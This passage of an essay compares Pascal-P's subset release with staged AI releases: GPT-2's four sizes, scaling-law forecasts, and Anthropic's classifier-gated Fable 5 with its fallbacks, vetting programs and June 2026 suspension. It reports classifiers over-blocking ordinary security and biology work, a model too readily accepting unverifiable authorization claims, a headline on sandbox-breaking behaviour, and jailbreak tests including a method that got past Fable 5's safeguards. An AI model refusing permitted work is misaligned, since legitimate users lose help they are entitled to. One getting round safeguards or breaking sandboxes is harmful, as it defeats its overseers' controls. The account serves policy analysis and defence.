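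Copenhagen filled one of the most common gaps by accepting procedures as parameters, but the programmer had to specify what parameters those procedures took, using a notation that standard Pascal did not have. Programs that used this feature therefore needed changes before they would compile elsewhere. The Tokyo group moved furthest from Pascal-P. It used Pascal-P to get started, but took most of its final compiler from a "trunk" by H. H. Nägeli in Zurich, a Pascal compiler with the machine-dependent parts marked for rewriting. The group rewrote about 1,200 of the trunk's 5,260 lines and added about 400 for its own extensions.

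Andy Mickel and John Strait of the University of Minnesota warned in July 1975 against careless "improvements" to Pascal. They had seen many sites alter an older CDC compiler in ways that violated the language's principles, and cited one that had added a step size to the for loop. When Mickel took over the newsletter the following year, he wanted people to use it to discuss changes before making them. This was sensible, but it depended on implementers choosing to take part.

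### UCSD Pascal

The most influential recipient was Kenneth Bowles of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). *Pascal and the P-Machine* (Maher, 2012) traces his interest to the university's 1974 decision to replace a Burroughs machine, on which students could run programs interactively, with an IBM machine that processed jobs in batches. Bowles resigned as director of the computer center in protest. He then saw the Pascal-P kit as a way to let students program on small, cheap computers instead.

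Bowles described the early stages in a letter to Sale in August 1975. His group was running Pascal-P on a Burroughs B6700 and using it to prepare a version for the PDP-11 minicomputer. Compiling the Zurich source code took about ten minutes of processor time. The group had changed the hypothetical computer's instructions to make programs smaller, because the whole compiler had to fit into a small machine's memory. It hoped to manage with 20,000 words of memory and eventually with about 16,000.

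By mid-1976 the system had grown to include a text editor and an operating system, all in P-code. That July the group tried it on a microcomputer, a small computer built around a single-chip processor. Maher writes that all the software from the PDP-11 worked immediately and without changes. From 1978 the group sold copies for 15 dollars. Apple released its own version in 1979 for about 500 dollars, including a card with the extra memory the system needed.

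UCSD Pascal had many features that Zurich's Pascal lacked, including better handling of text, direct access to any record in a file and separately compiled units. But it kept several of Pascal-P's gaps. In a comparison with Jensen and Wirth's manual, UCSD (1979) reported that its Pascal lacked dispose, pack and unpack, procedures and functions as parameters, and jumps out of a procedure, all of which were also missing from P4.

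UCSD offered substitutes for two of these missing standard features. Programs could free memory with mark and release, as in Pascal-P. They could leave deeply nested procedures with a new statement, exit, which ended a named procedure. The group found exit useful in its own compiler but discouraged its routine use. Programmers who had a substitute had less reason to ask for the standard feature, and every program that used one became harder to move to standard Pascal.

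A missing feature normally causes an error message, but a feature whose meaning has changed may go unnoticed and cause a wrong result. In standard Pascal, for example, the function eoln becomes true as soon as a program has read the last character on a line. In UCSD Pascal it became true for keyboard input only after the program had also read the end-of-line character. The change accompanied a sensible improvement, since under the standard rules a program would have waited for a keystroke before doing anything. But a simple loop for counting the characters on a line could compile under both systems and give an answer one higher under UCSD Pascal.

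Zurich had encouraged recipients to extend its compiler, but UCSD also set its own terms. The system's manual, *UCSD (Mini-Micro Computer) Pascal* (Ackland, Ander and colleagues, 1979), stated that the software belonged to a UCSD institute, that nobody could copy it without written permission, and that anyone who had obtained it from another source would get no support. Someone who bought a computer with UCSD Pascal therefore depended on decisions by UCSD or another supplier, and a new release from Zurich would have made no difference to them.

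### The disputed link to Turbo Pascal

Borland began selling Turbo Pascal in 1983, and it made Pascal popular on personal computers. In *50 Years of Pascal*, Wirth described Turbo Pascal as a descendant of the Zurich compiler. He wrote that Bowles's group and Philippe Kahn at Borland had "surrounded our compiler" with an operating system, an editor and tools for finding errors.

A reader disputed this in a comment on *50 years of pascal and delphi is in power* (2021), an article by Embarcadero, which now sells Turbo Pascal's successor, Delphi. The reader pointed out that Anders Hejlsberg had written the Turbo Pascal compiler in assembly language. It came from his earlier compiler, Blue Label Pascal, produced in 1981 for the Nascom, a British microcomputer. The comment relies on a quotation from Wikipedia, but it is more specific than the single sentence in which Wirth treats two products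 as one.

Wirth's description fits UCSD Pascal, whose compiler started from the Zurich source code. It is probably wrong for Turbo Pascal, because that compiler was written in assembly language and the Zurich compiler was written in Pascal. Borland could still have taken ideas from UCSD Pascal. Maher writes that UCSD Pascal inspired Turbo Pascal, and in *Pascal-P* Moore calls UCSD Pascal the prototype, though he concedes that Borland based its system on it only loosely. Turbo Pascal could therefore have resembled the subset without containing any of its code.

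### Did the subset become permanent?

Moore argues that Pascal-P accidentally created a de facto language, because many recipients never added the missing features. He thinks the kit made this more likely because it contained no example of implementing the harder parts of Pascal. In *The P4 compiler* he advises language designers not to implement a subset unless they are willing to see it become permanent somewhere. The *Standard Pascal FAQ* also treats the P-machine's Pascal as a dialect, alongside those of UCSD and Apple.

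The Pascal implementations at Hamburg, Caltech and Trondheim all lacked procedures as parameters in 1974. UCSD's still lacked them in 1979, although its programmers had by then written an editor and an operating system and added many extensions to the language. They were clearly able to do difficult work but had other priorities, and their students may never have missed the feature.

But a gap in a later compiler does not have to come from Pascal-P. Bruce Foulkes at the University of Manitoba wrote a compiler for IBM machines that did not derive from any earlier Pascal compiler, yet it too lacked jumps out of procedures and supported only the standard input and output files. Some features were evidently tempting to leave out even without Zurich's example. Moore also claims that Delphi retained most of Pascal-P's limitations, which looks too strong. Another reader of the Embarcadero article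 listed the parts of standard Pascal that Delphi lacked, among them the file procedures get and put. UCSD Pascal had both, so Delphi did not inherit that gap from it.

Some implementers did go on to support the full language. Moore concluded from the source code that P2 and Zurich's CDC compiler of 1974 came from the same original, and the CDC version handled all of Pascal. Tokyo's compiler went beyond the standard language, and the Warsaw group, which had P2 running on an IBM machine, was working on a compiler for full Pascal. Moore later extended P4 to the full language in a few weeks. He had plenty of memory and a finished standard, which recipients in the 1970s lacked, but his result suggests that they left the gaps at least as much from lack of interest as because of technical difficulty.

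A developer planning a staged release usually expects to decide when the next stage begins. Wirth's group in Zurich gave up that decision when it sent out the source code. Each recipient chose whether and when to extend the subset and which features to add first, so the next stage began at different times in different places, and in some it never began. For a programming language, the harm was mostly incompatible programs, and a recipient who restored a feature early was doing what the group wanted.

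An international standard eventually gave implementers a common definition of Pascal, against which people could test compilers. A working group formed in 1977, and by Moore's account the standard, ISO 7185, appeared in 1982, although HP (1992) cites it as ISO 7185-1983 in a manual for its own Pascal. No one had to adopt the standard, and by then UCSD and Apple had been selling their own dialects for years. It also had two levels, and a compiler could meet the lower one without accepting arrays of varying size as parameters. Turbo Pascal came out soon afterward and departed from the standard. In 2021 the reader who listed Delphi's omissions was still asking for procedures as parameters in the form the standard required.

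## Releasing smaller AI models first

In 2019 the American company OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest. GPT-2 wrote text by predicting one word after another, which it had learned to do from 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was holding back the full model because it feared malicious uses. It released a much smaller one instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

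### The four stages of GPT-2

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process, and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI was worried that people would use its models for fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It expected larger models to be more useful for these purposes because they tended to write coherent text more reliably. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the nine months allowed OpenAI to analyze the risks at each size and use what it learned from smaller models to make decisions about larger ones. They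 also hoped that the public would become more skeptical of what it read.

Four research institutions worked with OpenAI during this time, some with access to models not yet public. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of the model. A center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda.

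OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear evidence that people were sharing malicious code. Those discussing it seemed to have little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss states and sophisticated criminals, who do not usually plan in public.

### Replication before the last stage

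OpenAI could delay its own model but not other people's. In its August follow-up, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had also replicated it, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size model on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers. His follow-up, *Addendum*, disclosed that his model performed significantly worse than GPT-2, although most technical details were identical.

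Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-weight model in August, over two months before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if such models were hard to replicate. Training theirs from scratch cost an estimated $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen, then 23 and 24, wanted to show that this work did not require a rich laboratory.

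### What OpenAI concluded

By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Participants in a Cornell study had rated the credibility of text from the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. OpenAI's detector recognized that model's text about 95 percent of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used without other evidence. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

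Most of this evidence came from testing the largest model directly. OpenAI had already trained that model, so it did not need to estimate the model's credibility from the smaller ones. The evidence on misuse did depend on the staged public releases, and it was weaker. People who ignore a model because its text is unreliable might still misuse a better one, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text improved.

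Some findings carried over between model sizes better than others. Solaiman and colleagues saw no significant differences in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest models. But while detectors trained on text from larger models also worked well on text from smaller ones, detectors trained on smaller models' text did worse on larger models' text. A platform that had built its detectors during the early stages would therefore have had to rebuild them.

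### Critics and defenders

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively to the February announcement. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The online magazine The Gradient ran an open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

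Another argument for publication was that large models help detect machine-generated text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, found that its largest version recognized text from GROVER models with 92 percent accuracy. They concluded that developers should release large text generators. OpenAI's results weakened this argument, because a detector built on a model that did not generate text beat one built on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity.

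The critics were right that the delay could not keep such a model from the public for long. This does not show that it was pointless, since OpenAI had asked for a delay of months and got one. But its benefits are hard to measure, because nobody knows how much misuse an immediate release would have caused. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

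### Why a smaller model is not a subset

Pascal-P and the small GPT-2 were reduced in different ways. A Pascal-P compiler handled part of the language completely, and users like Pumplin could trace most failures to a particular missing feature. The small GPT-2 had no such list of missing features, and it could be used for the same tasks as the large one, usually with worse results.

Scores for the different model sizes also overlapped. In one Cornell experiment, a news story by the 774-million-weight model scored higher than both the largest model's stories and the real New York Times article. Leahy's replica showed that size did not fully determine ability. Two models of the same size and almost the same design may differ considerably in skill, whereas two correct Pascal-P compilers would accept the same programs.

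Smaller AI models also lack Pascal-P's upward compatibility with the full version. On some tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. Even a perfect guarantee of compatibility would cover only what the early stage can already do, while a cautious developer is mainly worried about what the next stage will add. Recipients of Pascal-P could look up the missing features in the manual for the full language, but no such manual exists for a model that is still in training.

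### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers can predict one property of a larger model fairly well. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. This relationship is called a scaling law, and a common formula for it is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other values from the results of smaller models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

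A low loss does not directly show which tasks a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) summarizes their work as showing that models scored no better than chance on some tests until developers trained them with a large amount of computation. If dangerous abilities arise this way, tests of a small model could be reassuring until the stage at which the danger appears.

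Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets a point only if it produces all ten digits of a number correctly. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will score about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per digit it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily, and a researcher who counted correct digits would have anticipated the improvement.

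Neither side was entirely right. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) conclude from later work, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, that a different measure removes some of the jumps but not others. The all-or-nothing score may also be what matters in practice, since an attack program with one wrong instruction may not work at all. A smoother measure can warn a developer that a model is close to writing a working program, but only if the developer has thought to test for that skill.

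### How far predictions reach

Lourie, Hu and Cho also reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Their standard was fairly strict, because it required a close fit to a simple formula linking scores to loss. Results also varied between research teams. On the same set of questions about everyday knowledge, one team's models got better and then worse, while another team's improved steadily.

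Predictions of a model's performance work better when they are based on models trained with closer to the same amount of computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to predict the success rate on a test of the model trained with the most computation, using the results of models trained with less. The predictions were useful when some of those models had been trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, and the errors grew when none had.

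Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar limit for loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and predicted the loss of one with 268 million. This worked only after they had tried many training settings, such as how strongly each correction changes the weights. With 4 settings per model size they could see no law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. The further they extrapolated, the more the predictions depended on E, and their estimates of E varied widely from sample to sample.

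Their predictions extended to models roughly ten times the size of the largest one they had used. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, this means about a hundred times the computation, so the two studies roughly agree. The largest of GPT-2's four models was 12 times the size of the smallest, but only twice the size of the next largest. A developer who takes steps this small has a reasonable chance of predicting the next model's loss if the training method and data stay the same. Predicting its abilities is harder. Earlier methods had not been tested on graduate-level science or competition programming, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), and these tests are closer to what worries developers than most of the 46 tasks.

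Developers change their methods between models, so another approach is to predict how later models will perform from earlier ones of any size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of open-weight models. For each amount of training computation, they estimated a score that only 2 percent of fine-tuned models would exceed, then checked this limit against models released later. On four of six tests, the share of models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, the limit kept rising as later models were released. They compared models only within the same range of computation, so their results do not show that the limit can be predicted for larger models.

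Forecasts of the best models have had larger errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) projected how highly users would rate the best models by January 2026, then converted those ratings into test scores. The method's typical error on older data was about 10 percentage points. Around the same time, a survey asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their median forecasts with the results.

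| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a fast-changing field, but the largest error was in cybersecurity, where an underestimate matters most for release decisions. Both cybersecurity forecasts were too low, by 16 and 20 points. Some survey participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from giving models more computation while they answer.

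The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 30 percent chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. That outcome alone does not prove the forecast wrong, but Epoch AI found that many participants had underestimated how much a model could help people with little training.

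Changes in method can make an old trend obsolete. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models of the older type improved by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best scores have since risen by about 14 points a year. One of the first, o1-mini, scored 137, while the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier scored 129. Nobody could have predicted this from a series of models that differed only in size. Forecasts still go out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in mid-January how long a software task AI could complete half the time, and by early March the prediction looked too low.

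### What staging by size can still provide

Releasing a small model first gives other people time to prepare, even if it is a poor guide to a larger model's abilities. It also shows what people want from such a system. People soon used GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and play text games, and OpenAI reasonably expected larger models to be useful for similar things. These uses depend more on people's interests than on the model's exact skill, so they probably carry over to larger models better than test scores do.

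The time between releases is valuable only if someone uses it and the larger model stays private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It also gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI let people use on the company's computers in 2022 before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, which ended that stage early.

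Testers with early access may also hesitate to publish embarrassing results if the developer can take their access away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral board to decide who gets access during a staged release. A stage could then provide independent evidence about the larger model, so nobody would have to infer its behavior from a smaller one.

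MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered its method worth repeating, but developers now seldom release smaller models first. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI published the 20-billion-weight and 120-billion-weight versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss on the same day in August 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash a month later. One exception is OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, eleven weeks before o3. It is unclear from the dates alone whether a larger model came later because of caution, cost or unfinished work.

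Size has also become a less reliable guide to ability. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released two models on the same day, and Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on Epoch AI's index, although the difference was within the margin of error. A developer who wants to release the less capable model first now has to test both. Some developers instead stage releases by user or subject, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos Preview.

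## Releasing one AI model with some subjects blocked

A developer can also release its strongest model to everyone but block help on certain subjects. The boundary is then between kinds of request, so the developer needs a way to classify each one. Pascal-P's boundary was nearly exact because its compiler checked every program against written rules. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, drew a boundary around cybersecurity and biology in June 2026 and had redrawn it several times by November.

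### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first restricted who could use its model rather than which subjects the model would handle. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that the general-purpose model was so good at security research that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic linked this skill to the model's general ability to write code.

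At first, about 50 organizations had access to the model and used it to search their own software for vulnerabilities. By June they had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations.

A list of approved organizations is exact, since an organization is either on it or not. But it does not limit what those organizations ask the model, and it shuts out everyone else. Willison thought the restriction was justified. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry" when only 200 organizations have it.

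### One model with two levels of safeguards

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

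Safety classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers to give it similar abilities. They can also stop a harmful answer partway through. If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable 5 answers about as well as Mythos 5 would. Otherwise, the system passes the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

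Anthropic can lift the blocks on one subject and leave the others in place. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity blocks. At the launch, Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version that would help with biology and chemistry but still block cybersecurity.

Anthropic chose these subjects because of what the model could do without safeguards. In its system card, a long report on the model's testing, the company judged that an unrestricted Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups make chemical or biological weapons. The model also scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic worried about distillation because the resulting model might have similar abilities and no safeguards. Fable 5 also limited help with building advanced AI.

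A Pascal-P compiler reported an error when a program used a feature it lacked. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user usually still gets an answer from a fallback model, Opus 4.8, which has some skill in the blocked subject. CyberScoop called Opus 4.8's cybersecurity abilities impressive but not unique, and the model's system card rated it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". The fallback makes a blocked request less disruptive for an honest user, but it also gives an attacker some help.

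Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks with the fallback turned off and without trying to evade the safeguards. The classifiers kept the model from making any progress. In another test, an outside partner asked for help planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of these requests, even when the partner used publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards.

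Anthropic also invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But that is only about six months of full-time work for one person, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

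### Harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked

At launch, more than 95 percent of sessions with Fable 5 involved no fallback. This figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and some of the fallbacks were correct, so a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US was mistaken to conclude that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 5 percent of harmless requests. Most users presumably never asked about security or biology, and people who worked in those fields could run into the blocks much more often.

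The same practitioner reported that ordinary terms in defensive work, such as "CVE" (a catalog entry for a known vulnerability), often triggered the fallback. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. These individual complaints don't establish an overall error rate, but they are consistent with Anthropic's description of its safeguards as stricter than ideal.

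Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks every attacker's request but also 5 percent of legitimate ones. It will block about 500 legitimate requests for each harmful one. The developer can reduce that number by requiring stronger signs of harm before blocking, but the classifier will then probably miss some attackers.

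In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why a narrower block was difficult. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

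### The withdrawal in June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It said it did this because of a government order, not because it had decided the models were unsafe. The United States had applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the country. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

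The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which it blocked as part of its safety margin.

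The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26 the government approved returning Mythos 5 to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

This is one party's version, and it does not explain the government's reasoning. It does show that the two sides had no agreed test for whether the safeguards had failed. Anthropic considered the case borderline, while the government considered it grounds for an export order. Users of Pascal-P could settle such a question by checking the language manual.

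Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest level regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic is right about what the Amazon researchers found, their method would presumably rank at or near the bottom.

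### Four categories of security work

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Much of the list concerns dual-use work, which can serve either defense or attack.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block |
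| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
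| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, working out how a piece of malware functions | Allow |

These categories are much less exact than the rules of a programming language. Working out how malware functions counts as benign and debugging it is prohibited, although a user may submit the same malicious program for either task. Some prohibited activities, such as evading security software, are also a regular part of defenders' work. For high-risk work, Anthropic writes that context distinguishes legitimate from harmful use: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

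The line also depends on what other AI models can do. A vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find is on the blocked side, but it moves to a lower-risk category once other widely available models can find it too. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that December, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same result would not matter, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By contrast, a program that belonged to the Pascal-P subset in 1976 still belongs to it, regardless of which compilers have come out since.

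### How the boundary moved

Anthropic loosened the biology blocks first. It trains the classifier on data based on a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. With advice from experts, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe the harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks. Fable 5 could answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

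Version 5.1 followed on September 1, again as one model under two names. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public version could now find software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. It still handed over requests for penetration testing and for vulnerability searches in compiled programs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop came from allowing work that Anthropic had previously blocked, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifiers had become at distinguishing requests.

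Customers had pushed for these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called the interventions a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. A company that sells access to a model loses business when it blocks too much, so it has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards.

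Version 5.2, released on November 9, produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than 5.1 in early tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Those cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and the biology requests go to Opus 5.

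If the two cybersecurity reductions applied to the same mix of work, users would now see about a sixth as many blocks as under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. In biology, they would see about a tenth as many as at launch. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes at different times and partly on different products, but the blocked area has clearly shrunk a lot in five months.

### Access for vetted users

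A classifier cannot verify from a request alone who sent it, so Anthropic vets some users in advance. Relying on what people say about themselves in a conversation would be risky. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, each including Mythos 5.1 and later models. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access and reports that the program absorbed Project Glasswing. Higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins. Only organizations can get Red Team Access, which they need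 for penetration testing. Organizations can apply to a separate program for biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic also gives business customers indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they can only receive a specific output such as a fix. This arrangement is closer to Pascal-P's kind of boundary, because the software determines the form of the output in advance. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but some risk remains because a list of vulnerabilities in someone else's code would be useful to an attacker.

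OpenAI has a similar program for cybersecurity, called Daybreak. As of late 2026, ordinary users get its general models with standard safeguards, which OpenAI considers suitable for work such as reviewing and repairing code. Approved defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, where several of these models refuse fewer requests. The other level, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, let users check whether exploits worked, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Axios also reported that defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models in general, so the problem was not limited to Anthropic.

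On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restricted access to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that security researchers set. That scope is a more definite limit than a general ban on harmful work, although it still depends on users being honest.

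Anthropic gives its vetted users the same model as the public, with fewer blocks, while OpenAI offers its most trusted users separate models through Daybreak Red. But OpenAI also has to restrict a general model, GPT-6 Astra, which was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale for cybersecurity. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open its advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

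### Written rules and estimated purposes

The Pascal-P compiler could check a program from its text alone. A safety classifier has to estimate the purpose of a request, which the text may not show. For example, a hospital's security officer and a criminal planning to extort the hospital could ask about the same software in the same words.

Better training can reduce a classifier's ordinary mistakes, such as flagging a blog post because it mentions security, but it cannot separate two identical requests. For those, the developer has to block both, allow both or find out more about the people asking, which is why the vetting programs exist. Vetting helps only with people who apply and qualify. It can also fail if a criminal steals an approved user's account or an employee of an approved organization misuses theirs.

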